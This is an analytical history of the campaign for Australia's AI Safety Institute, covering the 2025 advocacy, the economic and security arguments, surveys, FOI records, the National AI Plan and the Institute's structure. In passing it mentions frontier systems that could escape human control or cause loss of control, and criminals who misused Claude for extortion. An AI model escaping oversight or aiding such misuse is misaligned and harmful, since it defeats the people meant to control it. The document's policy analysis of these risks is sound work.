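Good Ancestors put the total value of AI adoption at between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year by 2030. It proposed spending A$8 million to A$50 million a year on the institute, which it described as 0.001% to 0.1% of the potential benefits. (The government eventually granted A$29.8 million over four years, slightly less per year than the bottom of that range.)

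The lower percentage is the lowest cost of an institute divided by the largest benefit, and the higher one is the highest cost divided by the smallest benefit. The arithmetic is right, but the percentages compare the cost of an institute with everything Australia might gain from AI, most of which it would gain without an institute. The relevant comparison is with the extra income an institute would bring, and Good Ancestors gives no figure for that.

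The A$45 billion at the bottom of Good Ancestors' range is probably the Tech Council's slow scenario, because a value 156% higher is about A$115 billion, the figure McGrath and Reynolds gave for AI's potential annual contribution. The A$600 billion at the top must come from another forecast. If so, most of the range reflects disagreement among forecasters, and only about A$70 billion of it reflects how fast Australians adopt AI.

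That A$70 billion, a Tech Council figure as reported by Good Ancestors, is the difference between fast and slow AI adoption, whatever the cause, so it does not isolate the effect of distrust. Businesses may also adopt AI slowly because they lack skilled staff, good data or a profitable use for it, which have little to do with safety. Good Ancestors' later *Australian AI Policy White Paper* further blurs the distinction between slow adoption and distrust by describing the same gap as a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust".

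It is also uncertain how much distrust slows adoption. In its 2023 discussion paper, the government said that Australia's adoption rates were relatively low, "due in part" to low public trust. Good Ancestors went further and called trust the primary factor. In its 2026 reply to the Senate, the government reported that 40% of small and medium-sized businesses had adopted AI and that Australia ranked highly in consumer use. People can evidently use a technology they worry about, though they might have used it more, or for more valuable work, if they had trusted it.

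The last step has the least support. Testing whether frontier models can help with weapons or cyber attacks would not obviously reassure a shop owner worried about customers' data or a chatbot's mistakes. An institute that did this well and published alarming results might even make people more worried. There is some evidence for the step. When University of Queensland researchers asked Australians what the government should focus on in AI, most chose preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes, and mandatory audits before release were the second most popular priority. These answers show that people wanted the government to do this kind of work, but not that they would use AI more once it did.

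However, even a small effect would have been enough for Good Ancestors' case. If the entire A$70 billion gap came from distrust, an institute costing A$50 million a year would pay for itself by closing about 0.07% of it. If distrust explained only a tenth of the gap, the institute would have to close about 0.7% of that part. A Treasury official could reasonably have thought the institute worth the risk. But almost any cheap measure that might improve trust would pass the same test, including the mandatory guardrails, which the government had presented as a way to build trust and promote adoption.

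Good Ancestors' fourth reason was that a government cannot oversee fast-improving AI without its own technical staff, and it cited the Robodebt royal commission and the warnings of AI experts. This argument does not depend on any of these numbers, and it justifies an institute even if the institute never raises adoption. It was also harder to put to the Treasury, because nobody could say what avoiding a catastrophe would be worth in the 2025–26 budget.

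## The 2025 election letter and the widening of support

On 24 March 2025, less than six weeks before a federal election, Australians for AI Safety published an open letter to the next government. The signatories wanted an AI safety institute and an Australian AI Act that would make Husic's guardrails for high-risk AI binding. Neither demand had appeared in the campaign's 2023 letter.

The letter relies on a comparison with aviation. According to the campaign's release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, Australians hesitate to use AI because the country has not built the frameworks that would give them confidence in it. The campaigners later added that strict safety regulation had allowed aviation to flourish. The comparison is a better argument for the AI Act than for the institute, because an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, whereas an institute can only test and advise.

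The argument for the institute itself was more about expertise and influence. Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford who writes about existential risk, warned that Australia might have "little say" over AI systems that would affect its future, and thought an institute would let the country help guide the technology. The campaigners also pointed to the government's own AI ethics principles, which call for AI to be transparent, explainable and reliable. Frontier models are opaque and hard to predict, and the campaigners suggested an institute could lead the technical work on both problems.

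By 7 April the letter had over 200 signatures, according to Australians for AI Safety's *The $600 Billion Question* (2025). When the campaigners delivered it in May, they gave the number only as "hundreds". Anyone could sign, and the campaigners counted public figures and "concerned citizens" together with the experts, so the total does not show how many AI researchers supported the demands.

### The scorecard and Labor's missing answer

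The campaigners also published an election scorecard, which set out the positions of parties and candidates on the institute and the AI Act, along with experts' assessments. Voters could look up the candidates in their own seat. The campaigners thought a hung parliament was likely, with neither major party holding a majority and a few independents able to bargain over policy.

Some small parties had answered by 7 April. The Greens supported an AI Act, the Animal Justice Party supported both policies, and the Libertarian Party rejected an institute as a "government scheme". The campaigners invited the AI spokespeople of the three largest political groups to an online town hall two days later. David Shoebridge of the Greens had accepted by the time they advertised it.

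The campaigners published the final results on 30 April in Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Four parties fully backed both policies: the Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia and Trumpet of Patriots, a right-wing populist party. David Pocock and other independents did too. Support came from both the left and the right, but not from any party that was going to lead a government.

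In its reply, the Coalition accused Labor of having "completely failed to take decisive action" on AI and mocked its roundtables and advisory bodies, but took no clear position on an institute or an AI Act. Taylor Hawkins of Foundations for Tomorrow, an advocacy group, called this "policrastination". Both parties got an orange question mark on the scorecard, and the campaigners quoted no reply from Labor.

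That question mark casts doubt on Startup Daily's later report that Labor had promised an institute before the election. If Labor had made such a promise, even in the last three days of the campaign or in answer to another group's questionnaire, people who wanted an institute would surely have reminded the government of it, and they did not. In mid-May the campaigners held ministers to the commitment made at the Seoul summit, not to an election promise, and the Business Council of Australia did much the same in June. Charlton and Ayres also cited Seoul in November.

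Labor probably made no such promise during the election campaign. The report may be a loose reference to the Seoul summit, which took place in Labor's previous term and so was also "before the last election".

Labor won a majority on 3 May, so it could govern without the independents who had endorsed the institute. Australians for AI Safety later wrote that tens of thousands of people had used the scorecard to look up candidates, and concluded that AI safety was becoming a national issue. But people may look up a candidate's position without letting it decide their vote, and neither of the two parties that could form a government had given a position to compare.

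### The national security argument

During the election campaign, Greg Sadler also argued for an institute on grounds other than public trust. His article, *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), appeared on 8 April in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank.

Sadler started with the United States, which was deregulating its technology companies and racing China to build AI that would rival human thinking. He concluded that American developers had become less likely to fix the most serious dangers at the source. These dangers were models that help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and advanced systems that escape human control. He argued that Australia therefore had to do more to protect itself.

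An AI Act was one way to do that, but Sadler thought it might be politically difficult. In March, an American industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had asked President Trump to take up Australia's News Media Bargaining Code in a trade dispute. The code is meant to make digital platforms pay for news. The same submission also complained about Australia's plans to regulate high-risk AI. Sadler argued that an institute would not carry that risk and would make Australia less dependent on other countries for technical expertise. He noted that governments had used such dependence as leverage in other areas of security.

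He also appealed to Australia's reputation, writing that the country was the only signatory of the Seoul Declaration that had not kept its commitments and that this was a bad time to break its word to Britain, South Korea and the European Union. He added that even China now had an AI safety institute.

The appeal to reputation is the weakest part. The declaration did not oblige anyone to create an institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* describes the commitment as one to advance the science of AI safety. Sadler did not cite a complaint from any of the three partners he named. Australia already had a seat in the international network and was doing joint work there, so it is unclear what the country was losing diplomatically.

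Sadler's prediction about the United States was more accurate, at least at first. Two months after his article, the American institute received its new name and mission, which according to hey.paris' *AISI international comparison* included American dominance of international AI standards. An ally with that mission might well be less willing to share an unwelcome finding about an American model. But the renamed centre kept testing models, so the American government had not left companies to deal with the dangers alone.

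The argument also has a gap. If American developers will not fix dangers at the source, an Australian institute cannot make them, and it needs their permission to test a model before release. It would therefore reduce Australia's dependence on friendly governments but increase its dependence on the companies. It could still tell ministers what a new model can do, so that they can secure government networks or tighten controls on dangerous materials in time. It could also judge whether another country's test results are sound. These are good reasons to have an institute, but they are more modest than protection from the American AI race.

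Sadler's best point is the one about trade, because it explains why a government might create an institute when it would not pass a law. It also weakened the case for the campaign's other demand, an AI Act. Sadler still saw merit in an Act, but he had told readers that the institute was the politically safe option, and a minister who agreed could create the institute and drop the Act.

*AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps*, a later article in The Strategist, gave the security case a firmer basis. It argued that dealing with unlikely but catastrophic events is the ordinary work of national security agencies. On that view, nobody has to show that an AI catastrophe is probable, only that it is plausible and would be very bad. The article's examples were also more concrete, and included criminals with only basic technical skills who had used Anthropic's Claude for large-scale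 extortion.

### A letter for the new ministers

The campaigners sent the open letter to Tim Ayres on 14 May, his first day as industry minister, and to Andrew Charlton. They said Husic had been slow to act and asked the two to "pick up the pace". The new government's treasurer, Jim Chalmers, made it a priority to raise productivity with AI, so the campaigners also told Ayres and Charlton that people would not use AI they did not trust.

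They supported this with a new study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. By the campaign's account, only a third of Australians trusted AI, 78% wanted stronger regulation, and half had experienced or seen harm from it. Information Age's *Aussies more scared than excited about AI* (2025) reports that the study surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and that Australians were among the least optimistic about AI. But it puts the share of respondents who had experienced or observed bad outcomes at 37%, and it is unclear whether that figure covers only Australians or everyone in the study.

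Nicole Gillespie, who led the study, also called for training, support at work and public education when she spoke to the magazine, because people who understood AI better tended to trust it and use it more. The study is good evidence that Australians distrusted AI and wanted more regulation, but weaker evidence in the case for an institute, which would not regulate anything or train the public.

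Along with the letter, the campaigners promoted a white paper in which Good Ancestors set out a programme for the government's three-year term. The charity wanted the institute to build expertise, assess risks, develop tools and help partners in the region. It also asked the government to:

- pass an AI Act
- give the voluntary safety standard specific guidance on advanced systems
- recruit leading Australian AI experts working overseas to its expert panel
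- bid to host an international AI summit and turn its agenda back to safety
- invest in computing infrastructure.

Good Ancestors suggested a global treaty for later years that could cap the capability of AI systems. An advisory institute was a small request by comparison. The charity said the matter was urgent because forecasters expected AI with human-like cognitive abilities within the same term of government.

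In August, Good Ancestors made the security argument to the Department of Home Affairs, which was consulting on the next stage of its cyber security strategy. Its top recommendation in *Horizon 2* (2025) was an institute. The charity complained that officials had taken a "watch and wait" approach to AI. It acknowledged that Australia had collaborated on some of the British institute's cyber security work through the international network, but argued that without its own institute the country could neither fully understand the risks nor deal with them.

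It had also surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law about five threats. For each one, the experts judged whether the government's measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how bad that harm could be. "Moderate" meant more than nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in costs.

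Over 93% of the experts thought the measures against loss of control were inadequate. The median expert thought losing control of an AI system would be catastrophic, with more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or A$20 billion in costs. The threats they considered most likely were people misusing models that anyone can download and modify, and AI agents causing harm through their own errors. The median answer for both was "likely or probable". Good Ancestors ran the survey itself, and experts who already worry about these threats may have been more willing to answer, so the percentages may not represent their professions. The survey is still more useful than most for deciding what an institute should do, because respondents rated likelihood and severity separately.

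### Who else wanted an institute

By November 2025, several organisations outside the campaign had asked for an institute. They agreed on little else.

The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, had spoken well of the idea in its 2024 submission on the guardrails. Its *Accelerating Australia's AI Agenda* (June 2025) made a full proposal. The institute would develop technical standards, devise methods for testing AI systems for bias, security and accuracy, and research the safety of frontier AI. "Crucially", the Council wrote, it "would not be a regulator". Government and industry would both fund it. It would also have statutory independence, which it would need because it would be testing the products of companies that helped fund it.

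Like Good Ancestors, the Business Council of Australia expected an institute to help Australian firms sell AI testing services abroad. In *Business Council unveils Australian AI report to secure leadership by 2028*, the council's chief executive, Bran Black, also said that recommendations such as an institute mattered because change was disruptive and challenging for many people.

The Business Council and the campaign disagreed sharply about legislation. The Business Council wanted the government to review existing laws for gaps first, and to pass a framework law only if it found clear evidence of them. It firmly opposed the European approach of regulating general-purpose models themselves, whereas the campaign wanted its AI Act to cover the developers of such models. When the government's National AI Plan later included an institute but no AI Act, the council welcomed both decisions in *National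 AI Plan an important step forward*. Black said the institute could help make adoption safe "without heavy-handed or duplicative regulation". The campaigners thought Australia needed both an institute and an AI Act, but the Business Council saw the institute partly as a way to avoid such an Act.

Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, wanted the opposite. In *EFA calls for urgent legislative action on AI safety*, published two days after the election letter, the group protested against a government decision to pause work on the guardrails. It listed an institute as one part of a binding legal framework, together with mandatory risk assessments and bans on uses such as inferring people's emotions. It mentioned the institute in a single line, citing the Seoul Declaration as the reason for it, and did not describe what the institute would do.

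Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA) repeated the request in August in *EFA slams Trump style AI deregulation* (2025), and asked for an AI law modelled on the European Union's. The Productivity Commission had just advised the government against new AI laws, including the mandatory guardrails, because they might hold back the technology. EFA called the commission's report a "free kick" to Big Tech, and Gradient Institute's *Response to the Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) called the draft recommendations on AI "fundamentally flawed".

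A week before the government's announcement, the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) recommended an institute in a report on AI investment published with the consulting firm Kearney. According to ATSE's *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025), the proposed institute would research the risks of AI and support legislators and businesses on topics from the security of models to crime committed with AI. Kylie Walker, the academy's chief executive, was pleased to see the government "take up" the recommendation. The public report came too late to have had much influence on the decision, since officials were already well advanced in planning the Institute.

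The evidence that the Tech Policy Design Institute supported an AI safety institute is second-hand. Startup Daily named it as a backer, and Australians for AI Safety listed it among the organisations that had called for an institute, along with youth groups such as Prevention United. Both lists were published after the announcement, and neither includes what kind of institute the organisation wanted or why.

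Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, described the institute she wanted in *The case for an Australian AI Safety Institute*, published in November 2025. She agreed with the Business Council that it should not be a regulator, and with Sadler that it should have no part in promoting adoption. But she thought foreign institutes concentrated on unlikely catastrophes, while current harm came from widespread use of existing tools. Her institute would test whether new models could help create chemical weapons, and would also monitor whether chatbots were playing a part in suicides.

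Michael Noetel and Alexander Saeri wanted a much narrower institute. Saeri accepted that someone should address every kind of AI harm, but said the institute "must focus" on severe or catastrophic ones. On a small budget, assigning evaluators to investigate chatbot incidents leaves fewer to test frontier models. But an institute that dealt only with rare catastrophes might offer regulators little help with their routine work.

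Chaney also modified the claim that Australia was the last country without an institute, writing that every member of the international network except Australia and Kenya had one. Her list of members includes Germany, India, Israel and Brazil, which were not among the network's ten founders.

### The Queensland survey

On the day of the announcement, the campaigners said the government was also responding to public demand, citing a new University of Queensland survey. Only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to make sure AI was safe, and 90% said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute "working to understand AI risks".

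Noetel led the survey, and the campaigners quoted him in the same release praising the decision and advising on who should lead the Institute. He was therefore measuring support for something he had publicly argued for. This makes the survey's method more important, though it does not make the numbers wrong. The sample was 933 Australians. According to University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), the researchers compiled the technical report on 26 November, the day after the campaigners used the results.

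The 90% figure depends heavily on how the researchers worded the question, and neither the campaign's release nor Noetel's article gives the exact wording. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) gives the figure as "9 in 10" and applies it to a group of safeguards: mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. If about nine in ten people approved of every safeguard the researchers mentioned, they were probably expressing a general wish for someone to check on AI rather than a preference for an institute over the alternatives.

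Other answers also suggest that an institute would raise trust less than the 90% figure implies. When the researchers asked what stops people from using AI, 57% named privacy and 32% named distrust of the companies that make it. Testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities does nothing for privacy, but it might reduce distrust of the companies if people heard about the institute's work and believed the institute was independent.

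The survey is better evidence that Australians would accept strict rules. Asked to choose, 74% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Four in five supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. These answers fit the campaign's focus on catastrophic risk, but they support the case for an AI Act, or something stronger, at least as much as the case for an institute.

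Noetel also returned to the aviation comparison. In the survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, but he wrote that by expert estimates AI was at least 4,000 times riskier, as if five Dreamliners crashed every day. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times as many would be 600,000, or roughly 330 per crash. The figure seems to be an average of expected deaths per year, not a count of current ones, and Noetel bases it on forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The comparison is therefore only as good as those forecasts, whereas airlines' safety record comes from counting actual crashes.

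A later survey also suggests that few Australians had been asking for this particular body. Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that in February 2026, three months after the announcement, only 9% of Australians had heard of the Institute or the National AI Plan. When the researchers briefly explained the two initiatives, most respondents thought they could be effective. Minderoo, a philanthropic foundation, was itself campaigning for safer AI, but such low awareness would not have suited it.

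## The announcement of November 2025 and the National AI Plan

In mid-July 2025 the government had no public position on whether Australia should have an AI safety institute. By 21 November its officials had drafted a media release announcing one. Papers the department released under freedom of information law show some of what happened in between, but not the decision itself.

### From the July brief to the December launch

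Officials had prepared a brief on AI for Ayres to use in parliament, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Industry & Innovation*, and last updated it on 15 July. It contained answers to questions he might face. If asked whether the government intended to establish an AI safety institute, Ayres could reply that Australia was working with other countries on the science of AI safety, that it was a founding member of the international network, and that Australian experts did the technical work there with the department's support. This answer neither confirmed nor ruled out an institute. Officials wrote it for public use, so they may already have been working on an institute in private, but Ayres was evidently not yet ready to promise one.

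The answer also doesn't mention the Seoul summit. In November, Ayres and Charlton both gave Australia's commitment there as a reason for the Institute. Officials mentioned the Seoul Declaration in the July brief, but only in a list of international statements that Australia had signed. If they had thought the declaration obliged Australia to create an institute, this answer would have been the obvious place to tell the minister.

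According to the brief, the government was also still "considering its approach" to the mandatory guardrails and "considering next steps" on an advisory body it had funded in 2024. It was preparing a National AI Capability Plan, which officials described mainly in terms of data centres, skills, Australia's competitive advantages and AI adoption. By December this had become the National AI Plan, and keeping Australians safe was one of its three goals.

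Ministers announced the Institute on 25 November, before they had finished the plan it belonged to. Officials had a draft of the plan by early November. Ayres's office sent back edited versions on 6, 9 and 16 November, according to emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. On 27 November one of his advisers sent out the latest text and said the office was still waiting for final edits from the prime minister's office and from the office of Amanda Rishworth, the employment minister.

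The edits the department released are all about workers. On 6 November the office asked for a longer section on how AI would affect them, and wanted it to say that technology in general can intensify work and increase surveillance. The 16 November version gave workers and unions "a strong voice" in how employers adopt AI. It also promised consultation, which had become "meaningful consultation" by 27 November.

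The emails don't show whether Ayres, a former union official, cared more about unions than about the Institute. Officials deleted nearly everything except the passages about unions under section 22 of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets them remove material irrelevant to a request, so the surviving passages probably show what the applicant asked for. Ayres's office may have rewritten the part about the Institute or left it unchanged.

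On 20 and 21 November, at the request of Ayres's office, the department gave it a list of people and groups who might be interested in the Institute, a draft media release and draft talking points. The submission of 24 November records this and also notes that the announcement would fall in National AI Week and coincide with a National Press Club event run by the Australian Industry Group, an employers' association.

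The date seems to have depended more on that calendar than on how far the preparations had progressed. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources described its planning as well advanced, but the schedule it released for the week of 24 November included setting up a project board, forming a project team and writing the establishment plan. In *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, Ayres (2025) was asked about Husic's earlier work on binding rules and said he had wanted "to use this week" to explain what the Institute would do.

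Officials and ministers also described the international commitment differently. In the submission, officials presented the announcement as renewing Australia's promise, made in the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris statements, to work with other countries on AI safety. The next day Charlton told reporters that Australia had committed at Seoul "to establish an AI Safety Institute". The officials' description is closer to what Australia signed.

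Ayres launched the plan a week later, on 2 December, at a lunchtime event at the Lowy Institute in Sydney. His diary, released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), lists the event as the launch of the "AI Action Plan".

### What the redactions hide

The submission of 24 November is the most detailed released paper on the announcement, but it did not ask Ayres to decide anything about whether to have an institute. Officials wrote of "the Government's decision" as already made and asked him to note how they would carry it out. The department has released the submission twice, and the second version shows more exactly which legal exemption covers each gap:

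- Section 34(3) protects the deliberations and decisions of Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers. It covers the first of the key points and most of a sentence about the announcement, of which only "and advice from your office" is left.
- Section 47C protects advice and deliberation within government. It covers what seems to be a second recommendation to Ayres, several longer passages and much of the column on risks in the establishment plan.
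- Section 33(a)(i) protects national security. It covers some shorter passages and one attachment.

The Cabinet exemption makes it likely that Cabinet discussed the Institute, but the released text does not say when, which options ministers considered, whether they weighed an institute against the guardrails, or whether anyone mentioned the campaign. The start of the sentence about advice from Ayres's office is missing, so the advice could have concerned the policy or only the date of the press conference. The submission does not include the stakeholder list, so it does not show whether officials considered Good Ancestors an interested party.

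Document titles give one hint of the analysis behind the decision. In its index of released documents, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists an attachment to a Cabinet submission about "artificial intelligence gap analysis". The email of 9 November, which carried a Cabinet marking, listed "Regulatory Mapping documents" in its subject line alongside the draft plan. These may belong to the same exercise, in which officials checked where existing laws fell short. If so, ministers had some analysis in front of them when they chose to rely on those laws. The titles don't show what the analysis found or whether it dealt with an institute.

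### The sentence about compliance

In their media release of 25 November, Ayres and Charlton promised that the Institute would have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". But the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on safety, gives that job to existing regulators, which the Institute will support "with independent advice". Agencies and regulators "retain responsibility" for dealing with harm in their own fields, and are to report any gaps in the law to the Institute.

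Officials were blunter in a private submission to Charlton in February 2026, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources later released. They wrote that the Institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers. In March the Australian Government (2026) wrote in its reply to the Senate committee that the Institute "will not be a regulator".

The ministers probably never meant to create an enforcement body, since they mentioned no new law or penalties. MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025) summarised the announcement that day as providing expert capability to "monitor, test and share information", almost the same words the government used in the plan a week later. So the plan most likely corrected a badly drafted sentence. It is unknown whether an official or someone in Ayres's office wrote that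 sentence, because the submission does not include the draft release.

The sentence still misled people. Pollock (2025) made it the headline of *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*. On 17 December, two weeks after the plan came out, Kneller and Lynch (2025), two partners at the law firm Gadens, were still telling clients in *Australia launches AI Safety Institute and releases National AI Plan* that the Institute was a "national watchdog" that would oversee AI and ensure companies complied with the law.

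The practical difference depends on whether a law already applies. If the Institute finds that a shopping chatbot gives customers false information about refunds, it can tell the consumer regulator, which can investigate under consumer law. The customers may be no worse off than if the Institute had enforced the law itself. But if the Institute finds that a new model is good at breaking into computer networks, and nobody has yet used it to do so, it could warn the government, but there might be no regulator with grounds to act, because developing such a model may break no Australian law. The mandatory guardrails could have given a regulator those grounds, depending on how the government wrote them.

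### What the government gave up

The guardrails had been close to becoming policy. In the radio interview, Lane reminded Ayres that Husic had consulted industry for 12 months and had said in January 2025 that the government was in the final stages of developing mandatory guidelines. Ayres said he was "building on the work" of Husic and his team, then talked about the Institute and the Seoul summit without saying what would happen to the guardrails. At the press conference, a reporter told him about a union survey in which finance workers complained that employers were introducing AI without guardrails. According to the transcript Ayres published, he spoke about how Australian workers had coped with earlier waves of automation, and again did not say what would happen to the guardrails.

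By then the magazine Information Age was reporting that the government had dropped its plans for a dedicated AI law, and the plan confirmed this a week later. Existing laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection and online safety, would "remain the foundation", and the safety chapter does not mention the mandatory guardrails. Startup Daily's *The Australian government releases DIY National AI Plan* reported that the government chose voluntary measures even on whether businesses should tell people when they use AI.

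The government argued that Australia's laws are mostly technology-neutral, so they already apply to AI, and that existing regulators know their fields best. It cited a Treasury review that found people buying AI products have the same consumer protections as people buying anything else. It also kept working on narrower rules, including further restrictions on apps that make fake nude images, and said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

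This is a reasonable case for products such as shopping chatbots. It is weaker for frontier models, because the government had accepted in January 2024 that existing rules did not sufficiently address their risks. The safety chapter of the plan does not explain what had changed since then. Frontier models had become more capable, so the gap in the law had presumably grown.

Charlton gave a different reason at the press conference, saying that any rules made today would "unquestionably be out of date" within six or twelve months, whereas the Institute could keep learning. That is true of rules about particular models or technical thresholds, but Husic's guardrails were mostly general duties, such as testing systems and managing risks, which go out of date slowly. The government could also have had both rules and an institute, with the institute telling a regulator how to apply such duties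 to each new model. Ministers proposed roughly this arrangement in 2026.

By the end of 2025, officials were presenting the Institute as part of the alternative to new legislation. In the November submission, they called it "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI", and the government later described it to the Senate as supporting its reliance on existing laws. This doesn't show that ministers created the Institute to replace the guardrails, since they could have dropped the guardrails without a replacement.

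The replacement is easier to show for the advisory body, which was supposed to be the permanent successor to the temporary expert group and give independent advice from industry, universities and civil society. Officials sent a submission about the selection process "with amended timeframe" on 25 June 2024, according to a list released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024), so the process had already changed by then. Applications closed that September, and ten months later the government had appointed nobody.

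In December 2025 the department told Jane Hume, a Liberal senator, that appointments to the AI advisory body would not proceed. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported that the department would instead rely on "existing mechanisms and targeted consultations" and on the new Institute. A spokesperson for Ayres said a "more dynamic and responsible approach" had replaced the body. The 2024 budget had funded the body and the National AI Centre from a single sum, so it is unclear how much the government saved.

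The Institute is a poor substitute for this body. Its staff can test models, which a committee of part-time advisers could not do, but they are public servants, who generally can't criticise the government in public as outside experts with a formal role can. David Pocock had complained in 2024 that Husic kept creating temporary groups instead of a lasting institute. He now had the institute, but not a lasting advisory group. In a Senate estimates hearing he accused the government of "basically giving us industry lines" and urged ministers to listen to independent researchers. Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, called the decision "a kick in the teeth" for business, which he wanted the government to hear from more.

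### First reactions

Hardly anyone opposed the Institute itself. Hawke came closest, telling Information Age that the Institute did "not make up for Labor's dithering". He accused the government of sending mixed messages, because Husic was still publicly arguing for an AI Act. He also warned that unions could use AI as a "trojan horse" to interfere in industry.

The Australian Council of Trade Unions was among the strongest supporters of the sentence about compliance. Its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, welcomed the government's commitment to give the Institute "the capability to hold developers accountable". He thought this was crucial for models built overseas, and complained that developers had taken people's work to build them. In the statement reported by Pollock, he also called the Institute a tool for all regulators, which is closer to its role under the plan. The Institute cannot,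 for example, make a foreign developer pay Australian writers or artists, so its value to unions depends on what regulators do with its findings.

Microsoft and the UTS Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, both stressed independence. Dudley-Nicholson reported that Mark Anderson, Microsoft Australia's national security officer, said independent and expert advice would be critical to making effective AI rules. She mentioned no reservations from the company, which had already backed the idea in evidence to the Senate committee in 2024.

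Edward Santow, co-director of the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025) and a former human rights commissioner, wanted technical expertise within government because of Robodebt, the unlawful automated debt scheme. His co-director, Nicholas Davis, said the new body should draw on the experience of people most at risk when AI goes wrong and stay independent of "vested interests". He also hoped it would give companies practical guidance so they could invest in AI with more confidence. Officials decided against this, telling Charlton in February that the new body would "not offer a public advisory service" and that the National AI Centre would pass on its advice to industry.

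UNICEF Australia welcomed the Institute as a step towards protecting children and said it had been urging the government to set up an AI safety body "with children at its heart".

The engineering academy, ATSE, welcomed the Institute as an important first step but wanted much more money for other things, including regional "AI factories" and a national programme to train AI specialists. After the plan came out, ATSE's *National AI Plan a starting point for sovereign capability; decisive action needed* (2025) was more critical, saying the government had not committed enough to Australian skills or to AI tools built in Australia. Its complaint was about industry policy rather than the missing guardrails.

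Others objected that the plan gives safety too little priority. One expert quoted by the science news service Scimex asked whether relying on existing laws might signal to global technology companies that "profit can come before Australians' safety". The expert also wanted sustained investment in the Institute and clearer guidance on how existing laws apply.

The campaigners had been more cheerful a week earlier. Sadler said that everyone he had spoken to that morning was "incredibly excited", and gave much of the credit to the people who had signed letters and contacted politicians. His colleagues were more cautious. Noetel thought choosing a leader was one of the most important decisions left. He wanted someone who focused on the safety of frontier AI and had "credibility in Silicon Valley", because the Institute would have to negotiate with AI companies for access to their models. Saeri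 worried about funding for salaries and the computing power that testing requires. For comparison, Australians for AI Safety pointed out that the British institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

Jisoo Kim, the director of ClearAI, wanted the Institute to advise the government on "where the red lines should be". An advisory body can give such advice, but another body has to enforce the red lines. The campaigners said they would keep pressing for regulation of high-risk AI. Seven days later the government published the National AI Plan, which did not include the law they had asked for.

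## What the Institute may and may not do

The government gave the Institute its mission in the National AI Plan, but in only a few paragraphs. Officials filled in the details in February 2026, in the submission to Charlton that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources later released. They set three objectives and matched each one with a function:

1. Help the government understand new developments in AI. The Institute monitors what AI systems can do, the risks they pose, their effects in practice and new ways of controlling them. It also evaluates advanced systems itself and works with the international network.
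2. Help agencies and regulators respond to risks and harms in a coordinated way. The Institute sends them evidence, keeps track of what they do about it, and helps make sure that nobody overlooks a problem.
3. Shape how people build, use and govern advanced AI, in line with Australia's interests. The Institute works with experts in Australia and abroad, and gives safety advice to the National AI Centre.

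Most of this work is for people inside government. At the press conference in November, Ayres said the Institute would also advise on regulatory reform and on gaps in the government's capabilities. The Institute may therefore recommend a new law, but ministers can ignore the recommendation.

### Upstream risks and downstream harms

In the plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources divided the Institute's subject into upstream risks and downstream harms. Upstream risks come from what a model can do and how developers build and train it. Downstream harms are the harms people suffer when someone uses an AI system.

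A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon is an upstream risk because the risk exists once the developer has trained the model, before anyone asks it for such help. Australians for AI Safety noted on the day of the announcement that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had reported that year that their latest models had crossed critical thresholds for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

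A downstream harm would occur, for example, if a scammer cloned a woman's voice and used it to persuade her father to transfer his savings. He would lose the money regardless of what the developer of the cloning tool intended.

The definitions of "upstream" and "downstream" both cover frontier and everyday AI. An everyday recruitment tool that learned from biased hiring records has an upstream fault. If a frontier model shut down a power station, the blackout would be a downstream harm. The government therefore left the Institute free to look at almost any danger from AI.

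The Institute's job advertisements give a better idea of where officials wanted to start. hey.paris quoted advertisements for roles covering mostly frontier risks: weapons misuse, cyber attacks, loss of control, influence on public information, and wider risks from increasingly capable general-purpose systems.

### The four teams

Officials divided the Institute into four teams. The Emerging AI Risks team follows technical developments, upstream risks and reports of downstream harm, so the same people should hear about both a model's unexpected skill and a new kind of scam. It gives early warnings to the rest of the Institute and to government.

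The Technical AI Safety Evaluation team tests advanced systems and does related research. It needs access to the models and produces findings about what they can do, what risks they pose and how they fail.

The AI Risk Advisory team turns this kind of evidence into advice for agencies and regulators on how to develop, use and govern AI safely. It also works with outside experts and the National Intelligence Community (Australia's intelligence agencies), so it can draw on knowledge that the evaluators could not get by testing models.

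The AI Regulatory Engagement team handles the Institute's dealings with the rest of the public service. When an agency sends a request or information, the team decides how urgent it is and who should deal with it. The team also checks whether regulators and agencies have acted on the risks they are responsible for, and follows changes in Australian and overseas law.

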